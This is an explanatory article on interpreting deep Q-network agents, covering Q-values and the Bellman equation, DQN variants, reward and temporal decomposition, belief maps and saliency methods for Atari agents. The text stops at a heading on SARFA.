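# Interpreting Deep Q-Network Policies: Methods for Explaining What a Value-Based Agent Has Learned

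## Deep Q-networks and what there is to explain

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A deep Q-network (DQN) is an agent that uses a neural network to estimate how much future reward each possible action will bring, then takes the action with the highest estimate. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the first DQNs, which were trained on seven Atari 2600 video games and given little besides the screen, the score and the list of legal moves. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) reported a larger version that passed 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of 49 games.

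A score measures how well such an agent plays, but not what it has learned. That knowledge is stored in roughly 1.5 million numerical weights, and no programmer wrote any of it as a rule. Interpreting a DQN means explaining the trained network in terms that a person can read and check. An explanation might identify which parts of the screen influence the agent's actions, or predict what it would do on a screen it has never seen. Judging such an explanation requires some knowledge of what the network computes.

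### The Q-function

At each time step the agent receives a state s, which describes the current situation, and picks an action a. The environment returns a reward r, which is a number, and a next state s′. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. The agent tries to maximise the return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

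The Q-function gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards. Its optimal version, Q*, assumes the best possible play from then on, and it obeys the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and E is the average over any randomness in the environment. So the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

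Suppose a corridor has three cells, A, B and C. In A the agent can take a prize worth 2 or step right to B. In B it can step left to A or right to C. In C it can take a prize worth 10 or step back to B. Taking either prize ends the game. Steps give no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| State | Action | Calculation | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | take the small prize | 2 | 2 |
| A | step right | 0 + 0.9 × 9 | 8.1 |
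| B | step left | 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 | 7.29 |
| B | step right | 0 + 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| C | step left | 0 + 0.9 × 9 | 8.1 |
| C | take the large prize | 10 | 10 |

An algorithm can compute these numbers by starting with zeros everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly. After the first pass, only the two prizes have nonzero values. The second pass updates B to account for the large prize, the third does the same for A, and the fourth gives the last entry, the step left from B, its final value. Until the third pass, the highest number in A is for the small prize, so an agent that acted on the unfinished table would take the small prize and end the game.

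C has the highest value of the cells, but a wrong choice loses the most value in A. The action gap, which is the difference between the highest and second-highest action values in a state, is 6.1 in A, 1.9 in C and 1.71 in B. The best move depends on the discount factor as well as the prizes. With γ at 0.4, moving right from A would be worth only 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.6, so the best move there would be to take the prize of 2.

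### From a table to a network

A table that works for three cells fails for Atari, where almost every screen is new. A DQN replaces the table with a network that uses the same weights, θ, for every state. Each Q-value is the network's estimate of the discounted future reward from taking a given action in a given state and then following the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

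The 2015 design has become the standard one. Preprocessing merges each 210-by-160 colour frame with the one before it, because some Atari objects appear only in every other frame, then takes the brightness and shrinks the result to 84 by 84 pixels. The network receives the last four of these images as a stack, because a single screen does not fully determine the situation (a still image of a ball does not show which way it is moving). Three convolutional layers then slide small filters across the image. The first has 32 filters of 8 by 8, the second has 64 of 4 by 4, and the third has 64 of 3 by 3. Their output feeds the last hidden layer, which has 512 units that each produce zero or a positive number. The output layer produces one number for each legal action, and there are between 4 and 18 legal actions depending on the game.

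That last step is a weighted sum plus a constant, Q(s, a) = wₐ · h(s) + bₐ, where h(s) is the list of 512 activations for state s. All actions share these activations and differ only in wₐ and bₐ, which is why so much interpretive work focuses on the layer that produces them. The 2013 network was smaller, with two convolutional layers and 256 hidden units, so "DQN" does not always refer to the same architecture in the literature.

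Training runs as a loop. The agent plays, mostly greedily but with some random moves: all of them random at the start, one in ten after the first million frames. It stores each transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay memory that holds the most recent million frames. At each update the algorithm draws 32 stored transitions at random, computes for each a target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

and nudges the weights so that Q(s, a; θ) moves towards y. This is the Bellman equation with the network's own estimate on the right-hand side. The random draw breaks up the strong resemblance between consecutive frames. It also stops the current policy from dictating all of the training data. The weights θ⁻ belong to a target network, a copy of the main network that the algorithm refreshes only at intervals. Without it, an update that raises the value of one state tends to raise the value of the next state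 as well, and with it the target, and the estimates can chase each other upwards. The 2013 version had replay but no separate target network.

Some choices that look like engineering fix what a Q-value means, and an interpreter who overlooks them will misread the numbers:

- Training clips every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. Q-values therefore count rewarding events rather than points, and the agent cannot tell a large bonus from a small one.
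- In games with a life counter, training treats the loss of a life as the end of the episode. The target there contains no future, so the Q-values forecast reward up to the next lost life.
- The discount factor is 0.99 per decision. A reward 100 decisions away keeps about 37% of its weight, and since the agent decides 15 times a second, that is less than seven seconds of play.

### Double DQN, the dueling network and Rainbow

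Much of the evidence on "DQNs" comes from descendants of the 2015 agent, and some of the changes affect what there is to read.

Double DQN reduces an upward bias in DQN's training target. The target uses the maximum of several noisy value estimates, which tends to be one that is too high. If all m actions in a state have the same true value and the errors are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the maximum exceeds that value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, or about 0.89 for 18 actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) compared DQN's estimates with the discounted reward that the trained agents collected, and the estimates ended up consistently too high across the six Atari games plotted. In Double DQN, the main network chooses the best next action and the target network supplies its value. The two networks are not independent, because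 the target network is an older copy of the main one, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), a study of the same bias, describes the correction as partial.

The dueling network splits the computation after the convolutional layers. In the design of Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, one stream of 512 units estimates V(s), how good the state is, and another stream of 512 estimates A(s, a), how much better or worse each action is than the rest. The network then combines them:

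Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (mean of A over all actions)

Wang and colleagues point out that subtracting the mean advantage shifts the outputs of both streams from their textbook values by a constant, so V is not exactly the value of the state. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking of the actions, so the advantage stream is enough to choose an action.

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combines double DQN and the dueling network with four more changes. Prioritised replay draws surprising transitions more often, multi-step targets add up several real rewards before adding an estimate of the rest, and noisy networks explore through learned randomness in the weights. With the fourth change, distributional learning, the network outputs a distribution of possible returns for each action, and the Q-value is its mean. Distributional learning matters most to an interpreter, but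 the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists prioritised replay and multi-step learning among the largest contributors to performance in Rainbow's original ablation, which removed one component at a time.

### What a value-based agent gives an interpreter

A DQN is a value-based agent, which learns Q-values and derives its actions from them. The main alternative is a policy-gradient agent, such as A2C, A3C or PPO, which learns action probabilities directly. Some policy-gradient agents also learn values. Saulières (2026) notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that A3C learns a policy and a value function jointly. However, this function estimates the value of the state as a whole, not of each action. Many of the best-known interpretability results come from policy-gradient agents, and they do not automatically carry over to DQNs because the outputs being explained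 are different.

A DQN's outputs are predictions in units of (clipped) reward. In an example from Pong, Mnih and colleagues show that every action has a value of about 0.7 as the ball approaches. A little later, "up" still has a high value, but "down" has dropped to −0.9 because moving down would now miss the ball and lose a point. A policy-gradient agent in the same position would give "up" a high probability without indicating how much reward "down" would lose. The DQN's values can also be checked against the discounted reward the agent goes on to collect, which is how van Hasselt and colleagues detected the overestimation.

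The agent's behaviour, though, depends only on the order of the Q-values. Adding 5 to every action's value in a state doesn't change what the agent does. After training a double DQN on the submarine game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that the average action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, was roughly 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. Nearly all of a Q-value therefore reflects how well the game is going, and an error of less than 1% is enough to swap the top two actions. A screen feature that raises all the values together may dominate a naive explanation of the Q-value while having no effect on the choice of action.

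A DQN also doesn't store an explicit model of the future. Both papers by Mnih and colleagues describe the method as model-free, meaning that it learns values from experience without estimating how the game responds to actions. In the corridor, the step right from A is worth 8.1 because it leads to a single prize of 10 two steps later. The value would be the same if the step earned a certain 8.1 immediately, or if it led to a coin toss between 16.2 and nothing, so we can't tell from the value alone which reward lies ahead.

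In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) make the seemingly contrary claim that a DQN learns an internal model of its domain without being trained to do so. Their evidence is that the last hidden layer groups game states in an orderly way, which they show using automatic clustering and two-dimensional t-SNE maps of its activations. The "model" is therefore a set of useful groupings. The transitions between groups come from recordings of the agent's play, and the network contains no simulator that one could query for the next screen. The two positions are compatible unless "internal model" is taken to mean such a simulator.

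### The questions an explanation can answer

"Why did the agent do that?" covers several requests that need different evidence.

Explanations of a deep Q-network can address three questions. The first is why the agent took a particular action, which means identifying the features of the current state that favored it and the alternative it was favored over. The second is what the agent does in general, which requires describing the policy across many states, including its habits and blind spots. The third is what the agent expects to happen. This is harder to answer because the agent has no model of the future, and a Q-value gives only the size of the expected reward, not the events that produce it. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) represents the chain of events that the agent has learned to associate with an action, with a mathematical guarantee that the result is consistent with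 the Q-values. In blackjack, the method distinguishes a well-trained agent from one that learned from a small, fixed set of hands by showing the final outcomes each expects after taking another card.

The remaining question is what in training produced the behaviour. The answer lies in past experience, such as the stored transitions whose removal would change the Q-values most, and cannot be found by analysing the current screen.

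Researchers classify their methods along similar lines but have not settled on one scheme. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sort 49 papers by the part of the agent that they explain: the features behind a single action, the learning process and the environment, or long-term behaviour. Saulières, whose later survey has the same main title and covers more than 250 papers, sorts methods first by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of play or one action) and then by how they explain it. Some methods are therefore classified differently under the two schemes. Milani and colleagues treat a decision tree that imitates a trained network as an explanation of single actions, since it shows which features lead to which move, while Saulières treats it as an explanation of the policy, since the tree is a readable policy. *A Survey on Explainable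 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also observes that some methods fit more than one of Milani's categories. These differences seem to be about classification, and they have little bearing on the evidence.

Two other distinctions are more useful. The first is between local explanations, which concern one decision, and global explanations, which concern the whole policy. Averaging many local explanations does not necessarily yield a good global one, since an agent can respond to the ball in one situation and ignore it in the next. The second is between built-in (or intrinsic) explanation, which comes from a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree, and post-hoc explanation, which starts from a finished, opaque agent. Almost all explanation of an existing DQN is post-hoc. The dueling network is a partial exception because its design separates the value of a state from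 the relative advantage of each action.

Post-hoc methods raise the problem of faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation describes what the network computes. Milani and colleagues use the word fidelity for how closely an explanation matches the model's true prediction, and distinguish it from relevancy, which is whether the explanation gives its audience any insight. An explanation can be high in one and low in the other. Some systems learn from human-written examples to produce fluent reasons for an agent's moves. Milani and colleagues caution that these reasons may be plausible but not valid, and so may earn trust without reflecting how the agent makes decisions.

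An explanation can match the agent's actions without matching its computation. Suppose a DQN learns the corridor from pictures that always show the large prize at the right-hand end, and it walks right every time. "It heads for the large prize" and "it walks right whatever is on the screen" both predict every recorded move. To tell them apart, one has to intervene by drawing the large prize at the left-hand end, starting the agent in the middle, and seeing which way it goes.

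## Reading and splitting the Q-values

The Q-values are the easiest part of a DQN to inspect. The network computes one for every action at every decision, so a researcher only has to save them while the agent plays.

### Value curves

A value curve plots the highest Q-value at each step over a stretch of play. Mnih and colleagues published one in 2015 for Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. While the agent clears the lowest bricks, the curve stays around 17, with a small peak for each brick. The value climbs to about 21 just before the ball breaks through to the top of the wall. It passes 23 once the ball is through, because the ball can then bounce along the upper side of the wall and remove many bricks without returning to the paddle.

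The curve climbs to 21 before the extra bricks fall, which is good evidence that the network has learned to connect a nearly open wall with reward. The level of the curve is harder to interpret. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value of about 17 could mean one brick every six decisions or 17 bricks at once followed by nothing. The curve also tracks only a single number, so it can't explain a choice between actions. Explaining that choice requires the separate Q-values, as in the Pong example.

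### The action gap and state importance

Suppose an agent in a similar paddle game has four actions, and in one state its Q-values are 4.6 for left, 4.0 for stay, 3.9 for fire and 2.1 for right. The agent moves left. The action gap, which is the difference between the highest and second-highest values, is 0.6. The state importance, which is the difference between the highest and lowest values, is 2.5.

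A state's importance can be high because one action is much worse than the rest or because one is much better. Here left, stay and fire lie within 0.7 of one another, so the importance is high because of one bad move. If stay and fire were also worth 2.1, the importance would still be 2.5, but left would be the only good move and the action gap would grow to 2.5. Summaries that use this measure to pick out "important" moments of an agent's play will mix the two kinds of state.

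### Why the raw numbers can mislead

Action gaps in Atari games tend to be small relative to the Q-values, like the 0.04 against 15 in Seaquest, partly because a single wrong move is usually easy to undo. In the corridor example, stepping the wrong way from the middle cell lowered the value by 1.71 when the discount factor was 0.9. At the DQN's usual 0.99, the same mistake lowers it by about 0.2 out of 9.9, because the agent can turn round and still collect the large prize two steps late. A Q-value estimates the return if the agent plays greedily from the next decision onwards, so at 15 decisions a second, the gap reflects a mistake that lasts only a fifteenth of a second. A tiny gap therefore doesn't mean that the agent could make the second-best move for a whole second without reducing its return.

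Estimation error produces gaps too. In the earlier illustration of overestimation, where m actions have the same true value, the highest estimate exceeds the second-highest by an average of 2/(m + 1) (the gap) and the lowest by 2(m − 1)/(m + 1) (the importance). With four actions, the gap is 0.4 and the importance is 1.2, even though the choice of action makes no difference. With 18 actions, the gap falls to about 0.11, but the importance rises to 1.79. If the paddle agent's errors were this large, its gap of 0.6 would be weak evidence that left is better than staying still. To check whether left is better, one can restart the game from that state many times, force each action in turn, and add up the discounted reward that follows.

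The overestimation that van Hasselt and colleagues measured does not change the gap or the importance if it raises every action's Q-value by the same amount, but uneven errors can change how the actions rank.

The Q-values of rejected actions deserve particular suspicion because the agent rarely tests them. If it chooses one move in ten at random, it randomly tries each of four actions in only 2.5% of its decisions, and each of 18 in about 0.6%. An underestimate can persist because the agent avoids the action, whereas an overestimate leads it to take the action and store the disappointing result in its replay memory. State importance depends on the lowest Q-value, which is often the least tested. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues similarly point out that explanations comparing actions need accurate values for the actions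 the agent would not take, and therefore substantial exploration during training.

Because of reward clipping, a DQN also does not learn that Breakout awards more points for bricks higher up the wall. If its Q-values are higher for actions that lead to hitting those bricks, the reason must be something other than the extra points, such as the run of easy bricks that follows.

### Splitting by reward type

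Even an accurate Q-value of 4.6 mixes everything the agent stands to gain or lose. Reward decomposition separates these by learning one Q-function for each type of reward. The agent adds them up and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the designer of the paddle game gives a reward of 1 for each brick and −4 for each lost life, and does not clip them. The network might then produce these values for the best and worst actions:

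| | Bricks | Lost lives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5.0 | −0.4 | 4.6 |
| Right | 5.3 | −3.2 | 2.1 |
| Left minus right | −0.3 | +2.8 | +2.5 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a reward difference explanation. Moving right would bring slightly more reward from bricks, but the expected loss from lost lives would be much greater. The explanation depends on which action is compared with moving left. If staying still were worth 4.4 for bricks and −0.4 for lost lives, the agent would prefer left to staying still only because of the bricks.

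With eight or ten reward types, the full list of differences is hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of the chosen action's advantages that outweighs the sum of its disadvantages. In the table, the total disadvantage is 0.3, so the lost-life advantage of 2.8 is enough by itself.

The second half of the definition identifies the disadvantages that make all those advantages necessary. If the differences are +2.0, +1.5, +0.4, −2.2 and −0.1, the disadvantages total 2.3, so the explanation needs both +2.0 and +1.5. Without the smaller one, the −2.2 alone would outweigh the +2.0. The short explanation therefore contains +2.0, +1.5 and −2.2.

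Training has to keep the parts consistent with one another. In the version for deep networks, drDQN, each reward type c has the target

y_c = r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺; θ⁻)

where a⁺ is the action with the highest total across all reward types in the next state. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), lets each reward type use its own best next action instead. This makes each part easier to learn, but the parts can then describe futures that exclude one another.

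The damage is visible in Cliffworld, a small grid game where reaching a treasure ends the game and gold bars elsewhere give a reward without ending it. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent repeatedly moves right into a wall until time runs out. Its Q-values for each type of reward are calculated as if it will go for that reward next, so bumping into the wall appears to keep both the gold and the treasure available. Moving up would collect the treasure but end the game before the agent could get the gold.

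Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the table version of their method converges to the correct value for each reward type, given enough visits to every state and action. They also computed the exact values for Cliffworld and found that drDQN's deviation from them fell almost to zero, while HRA's stayed large. The proof does not extend to deep networks, and the Cliffworld test provides little evidence about them, because the network it used was linear and took a code for the agent's cell as input, so it amounted to a table.

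Their other case study, Lunar Lander, used a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The task is to land a rocket with three engines. The reward combines a landing bonus, a crash penalty and fuel costs with "shaping" rewards, which the game's designers added to guide learning. The drDQN agent landed safely, but the shaping rewards for speed and distance accounted for almost all of its preferences, even near the ground, where the risk of crashing should matter most. The decomposition also exposed a training fault that an interpreter could easily have missed with only the total Q-value. The HRA agent had large positive values for reward types that can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early on that the training targets then amplified.

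Good performance isn't enough to validate the separate Q-values for each reward type. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which also tests such explanations on people, reports that HRA learned a highway-driving game about as well as an agent without decomposition. But HRA trains each reward type on its own policy, so the resulting values may not describe the policy the agent follows.

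Milani and colleagues note that the designer must split the reward before the agent starts learning, which is the method's main drawback. The game must report each reward type separately, which an Atari score does not do, and the network needs one output for every pair of action and reward type, though the types can share its lower layers. The result explains only the agent trained this way, not an existing DQN that learned from the total reward, even if both play equally well. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* applies the idea to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy alongside the values, so its evidence isn't about DQNs.

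### Splitting by time step

The lost-life value of −3.2 in the paddle game still does not show when the loss would occur. With a penalty of 4, it could represent an 80% chance of losing a life now or a certain loss about 22 decisions later.

Temporal reward decomposition addresses this by splitting each Q-value along the time axis. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate it with a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 each, or up to reach a chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95 the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up, which look like similar prospects. The split values are

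- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81
- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

The undiscounted rewards are equal, and the drone flies down only because the coins come sooner.

For each action, the network outputs the expected discounted reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for everything later. These add up to the Q-value, because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. For training, the first entry of the target is the reward the agent has just received. The remaining entries are the forecasts for the best action in the next state, discounted and shifted by one place, with the last two added together. Towers and colleagues also tried training on the sum alone, but the network did not learn the correct split, which is unsurprising because many different sequences add up to the same total.

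Long forecasts need many outputs. With 18 actions and 40 future steps, the output layer grows from 18 numbers to 738. Having each output cover several steps, such as five, makes the layer smaller but the timing only approximate.

Towers and colleagues started from published DQNs for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman and used each one as a teacher for a new network. The new network learned for a million steps from the teacher's recorded play, then for four million steps in the game, with an extra term in the loss that pulled its policy towards the teacher's. One training run took about seven hours on a single graphics card. In the one set of runs for which they list final scores, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pacman, against 386.9, 1,324 and 2,433 for their teachers.

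In the Space Invaders state that Towers and colleagues show, the retrained agent predicts a reward every eight or nine steps, and in the Breakout state every 15 or so. Rewards expected soon appear as sharp peaks, while later ones are spread over several steps. Since clipping makes each reward in these games either 0 or 1, Towers and colleagues read the height of a peak as the agent's confidence that a reward will arrive at that step. The height is a reliable probability only if the forecasts are well calibrated.

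Comparing the forecasts for two actions can also show that the choice between them hardly matters. In Seaquest, the forecast for firing has an early peak and the forecast for waiting has a similar one slightly later, after which the two are the same. The choice changes only the timing of one reward. A small action gap would not show this, because two very different futures with similar totals could also produce one.

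The retrained agents play at least as well as their teachers, and their Q-values are close to the teachers' Q-values. They may still choose different actions, because action gaps can be so small that a slight difference in Q-values changes which action ranks highest. An explanation drawn from the retrained network is therefore direct evidence only about that network. Applying it to the teacher would at least require checking how often the two choose the same action, especially in the states under discussion.

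Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, extend the split from rewards to outcomes in general. Their method learns to predict what will happen at each future step after either the best action or a worse one. Forecasts of reward alone may not tell people much. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether 100 participants could identify the goals of DQNs trained to pursue different goals in Ms. Pacman. With temporal reward summaries, participants chose the right goal 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

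### Why Q-values do not determine the future events

A sequence of expected rewards still omits the events that produce them. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield argue that it is impossible in general to recover those events from a trained agent's Q-values.

Their example has a start state with two actions, each leading to a different room. Each room offers a choice between rewards of 2 and 1, and there is no discounting. An agent that plays well gets 2 in either room, so both first actions have a Q-value of 2. The value of the start state is also 2, which doesn't indicate which room the agent is heading for.

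The difficulty doesn't depend on ties between optimal policies, although this example and the theorem it supports do, and exact ties must be rare in a trained network. For example, suppose a game has two versions, and the only action at the start of each is "go". It leads to a red room in one version and a blue room in the other, and each room contains a single prize worth 2. Some rounds begin inside a room, so agents in both versions learn about both rooms. They end up with identical tables, which give a value of 2 to "go", the red prize and the blue prize. Because the same numbers are correct in both games, no analysis of them can show which room comes next.

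The argument rules out methods that use only the Q-values. Someone who also has the game can let the agent play on and watch which room it enters. Yau and colleagues object that simulation shows how the agent behaves now, whereas its Q-values come from what happened in training. The two can differ if the game has changed since training, if the learning method is biased, or if the replay memory held an unrepresentative sample, as with their blackjack agent that learned from a small, fixed set of hands. Simulation is therefore the right tool for predicting what the agent will do, but the training history matters for understanding why it valued an action so highly.

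### Belief maps

The remedy that Yau and colleagues propose is to record the expected events during training. Alongside the Q-values, their method learns a belief map, H(s, a), which lists how often the agent should expect to reach each later state and action, with later visits discounted. Each time the Q-value changes, the method also updates the map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

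Here α is the learning rate, 1(s, a) is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the current state and action, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. This is the Q-learning update with the visit marker 1(s, a) in place of the reward.

In the corridor with γ at 0.9, the map for stepping right from A has an entry of 1 for that step, 0.9 for stepping right from B and 0.81 for taking the large prize in C. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives the Q-value, 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Yau and colleagues prove that, when the map and the Q-values are stored in tables, this sum equals the Q-value throughout training if both start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action.

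A DQN starts from random weights, so the guarantee fails at the first step. A second network has to approximate the map, and its errors need not match those of the DQN. Yau and colleagues warn that the map could then misrepresent the agent's intention. Their DQN experiments use two small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and driving a taxi around a grid. In the taxi game, the DQN's map at first overlays several possible routes, then narrows to the shortest one as the taxi nears its goal. For a table-based taxi agent, comparing the maps of the best and second-best actions revealed two equally good routes, an example of the tie in the theorem.

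The method doesn't change the Q-learning updates, so it explains the same agent that training would have produced without it. However, it has to run during training, and the belief network can be larger than the DQN. For CartPole, Yau and colleagues divided the states into 162 groups, and the belief network needed 648 outputs where the DQN needed two. Listing every possible Atari screen would be infeasible. They suggest that a map over human concepts could scale better, so that an explanation of a chess move might mention a pinned knight that the move will lead to.

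### Embedded self-predictions

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, built agents along similar lines, with features that people choose in advance. For each action, one network forecasts how much of each feature will accumulate under the greedy policy, for instance how the rocket's tilt will change or how much fuel it will burn. Another network combines these forecasts into a Q-value:

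Q(s, a) = C( F(s, a) )

where F is the list of forecasts and C the combining network. The Q-value has no other route to the state, so the forecasts can't be a commentary that the agent ignores. The arrangement is circular, since the forecasts depend on the policy and the policy depends on the forecasts, but a variant of DQN training can learn both together.

To explain why the agent prefers one action, Lin and colleagues compare its forecasts with those for the alternative. If C were a weighted sum, each feature's contribution would be its weight times the difference in forecasts. For a nonlinear C, they use integrated gradients, which replace the weight with the average slope of C along a straight line from the alternative's forecasts to the preferred action's. Suppose C squares a single forecast, which is 3 for the preferred action and 1 for the other. The slope rises from 2 to 6, so the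 average is 4, and the contribution is 4 × (3 − 1) = 8, which equals the difference between 9 and 1. The contributions always add up to the difference in Q-values, so the method for finding minimal sufficient explanations applies here too.

This structure did not make the agents noticeably worse. Over ten training runs each, they matched ordinary DQNs in CartPole and Lunar Lander. In Tug of War, a strategy game built on StarCraft 2, an agent with 17 features won nearly every game against its training opponent. Lin and colleagues also checked the forecasts against simulations of the agents' play and found that the errors were small by the end of training.

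The explanations exposed some mistakes. When the cart in CartPole was near the right-hand edge, the agent pushed it left, mainly because of the cart's position. In the mirror image of that state, with the cart about to leave the track on the left, the agent pushed left again, this time mainly because of forecasts about the pole's angle. In Tug of War, an agent facing a new opponent lost its bottom base although it had the resources to defend it. The agent correctly forecast that a stronger defence would help, but the damage it expected to do in the top lane contributed more to its decision. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agents had rarely met such situations in training. This is plausible, and one could test it by training the agents on more such situations and seeing whether their choices change.

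Lin and colleagues call these explanations sound, meaning that the contributions account for the whole preference. This guarantee covers only the step from forecasts to Q-values, and how the first network computes its forecasts from the state remains as opaque as in any DQN. As with reward decomposition, someone must choose the features and train a new agent from scratch, and the explanations apply only to that agent.

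### Explaining a DQN that is already trained

An interpreter who cannot retrain the agent can freeze it and train a separate network to evaluate its policy, though this option is more limited. The target for each reward type is the same as in drDQN, except that the frozen DQN picks the next action. This also works for rewards at separate time steps or for chosen features, as long as the recordings include them and cover enough of the actions the agent rejects.

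This leaves the original agent's behaviour unchanged, but the parts need not add up to its Q-values. If the DQN gives the action "left" a value of 4.6 and the separate network's parts add up to 3.8, the difference of 0.8 could be overestimation by the DQN or error in the separate network. Replaying the game from that state would help show which. Even a perfect evaluation would describe only the consequences of the agent's choices, which the agent still makes using the original Q-values, including any errors in them.

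## Saliency maps of the pixels behind a decision

Splitting a Q-value by reward or by time shows what the network predicts, but not which parts of the screen that prediction depends on. A saliency map marks how strongly each part of the input affects the network's output. Most kinds need only a trained DQN and a screen to run it on.

The network has up to 18 outputs, so a saliency map may show which pixels affect the Q-value of the chosen action, all the Q-values together, or the difference between two actions' Q-values. These maps can look quite different for the same screen because nearly all of a Q-value reflects how well the game is going.

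### Input gradients

The cheapest map measures how much a Q-value would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Close to a given screen s₀, the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its inputs:

Q(s, a) ≈ w · s + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

The weights w are the gradient. A single backward pass through the network computes all 28,224 of them, one for each pixel in four 84-by-84 frames, and the map shows their sizes.

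Wang and colleagues computed a saliency map for each stream of their dueling network, using |∇V(s)| for the state value and |∇A(s, a*)| for the advantage of the best action a*. In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlights the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map is nearly blank while the road ahead is clear, and highlights a car once it is directly in front. This fits the game, since steering matters only when a collision is near, but the published comparison covers only two moments of play.

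An ordinary DQN has no separate value and advantage streams, but its Q-values are enough to make both maps. In a dueling network, the average of the Q-values over all actions equals V because the advantage terms cancel. The gradient of the average Q-value therefore gives a value map for any DQN. Subtracting that average from Q(s, a) and taking the gradient gives an advantage map. To explain a choice between two actions, one can take the gradient of the difference between their Q-values.

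Gradients measure the effect of only tiny changes, so a saliency map based on them can miss an important object. Suppose a Q-value rises by 1 as the ball's brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then levels off. If the ball's brightness is 0.9, darkening it slightly changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, but erasing the ball would lower the Q-value by 1. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, add that the change a gradient describes often has no physical meaning. It may be a scatter of slightly altered pixels that would never appear in the game.

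### Blurring patches and removing objects

Perturbation methods make a visible change to the screen, run the network again and measure the difference. Greydanus and colleagues blur one small patch at a time:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + B ⊙ M

Here I is the original frame, B is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the centre of the patch and fades with distance. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The method uses a blur because a grey square would add edges and a colour of its own. Blurring a ball leaves it on the screen but makes its exact position less certain.

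Their agents were A3C agents. The score of a patch for the policy is

S = ½ Σ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

where uₐ and u′ₐ are the numbers from which the network computes the probability of action a, before and after the blur. A second map, for the state value, uses ½(V − V′)². Placing a patch at every fifth pixel of an 80-by-80 frame takes 256 runs of the network.

In Pong, the policy map of a strong agent marks little besides the agent's own paddle while the ball approaches. After the agent hits a shot that the opponent can't return, the map marks almost only the ball. Greydanus and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploits a predictable opponent, so it had little need to track the ball. But they blurred only the current frame, and these agents have a memory, so the network could instead have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames. Blurring the ball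 in several consecutive frames would help distinguish the two explanations.

A DQN has no such memory, but it receives four frames at once. A saliency map made by erasing the ball from only the newest frame measures how the network responds to a ball that has just vanished, while one made by erasing it from all four measures how it responds to a game without a ball.

Using Q-values instead of uₐ causes a larger problem, because the score adds up the changes for all actions. If blurring a patch lowers all 18 Q-values by 0.5, the score is 2.25. If it lowers only the chosen action's Q-value by 0.5, the score is 0.125, even though only the second change could alter what the agent does.

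Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, remove whole objects instead of blurring patches. Their program finds each object by sliding a small picture of it across the screen until it matches, then paints over the object in the background colour. The object's score is

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

where s₀ now stands for the screen without the object and a for the action the agent chose. A positive score means that the object raises the Q-value of that action, and a negative score means that it lowers it. In one Ms. Pacman screen, where a double DQN moves right, the gradient map marks a vague region, while the object map ranks separate items.

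The sign is useful because a threat and a prize can look the same on a map of squared changes. But reward clipping limits what an object map of a standard DQN can show, so Iyer and colleagues trained their object-aware agents on rewards scaled by the largest reward in the game.

### SARFA

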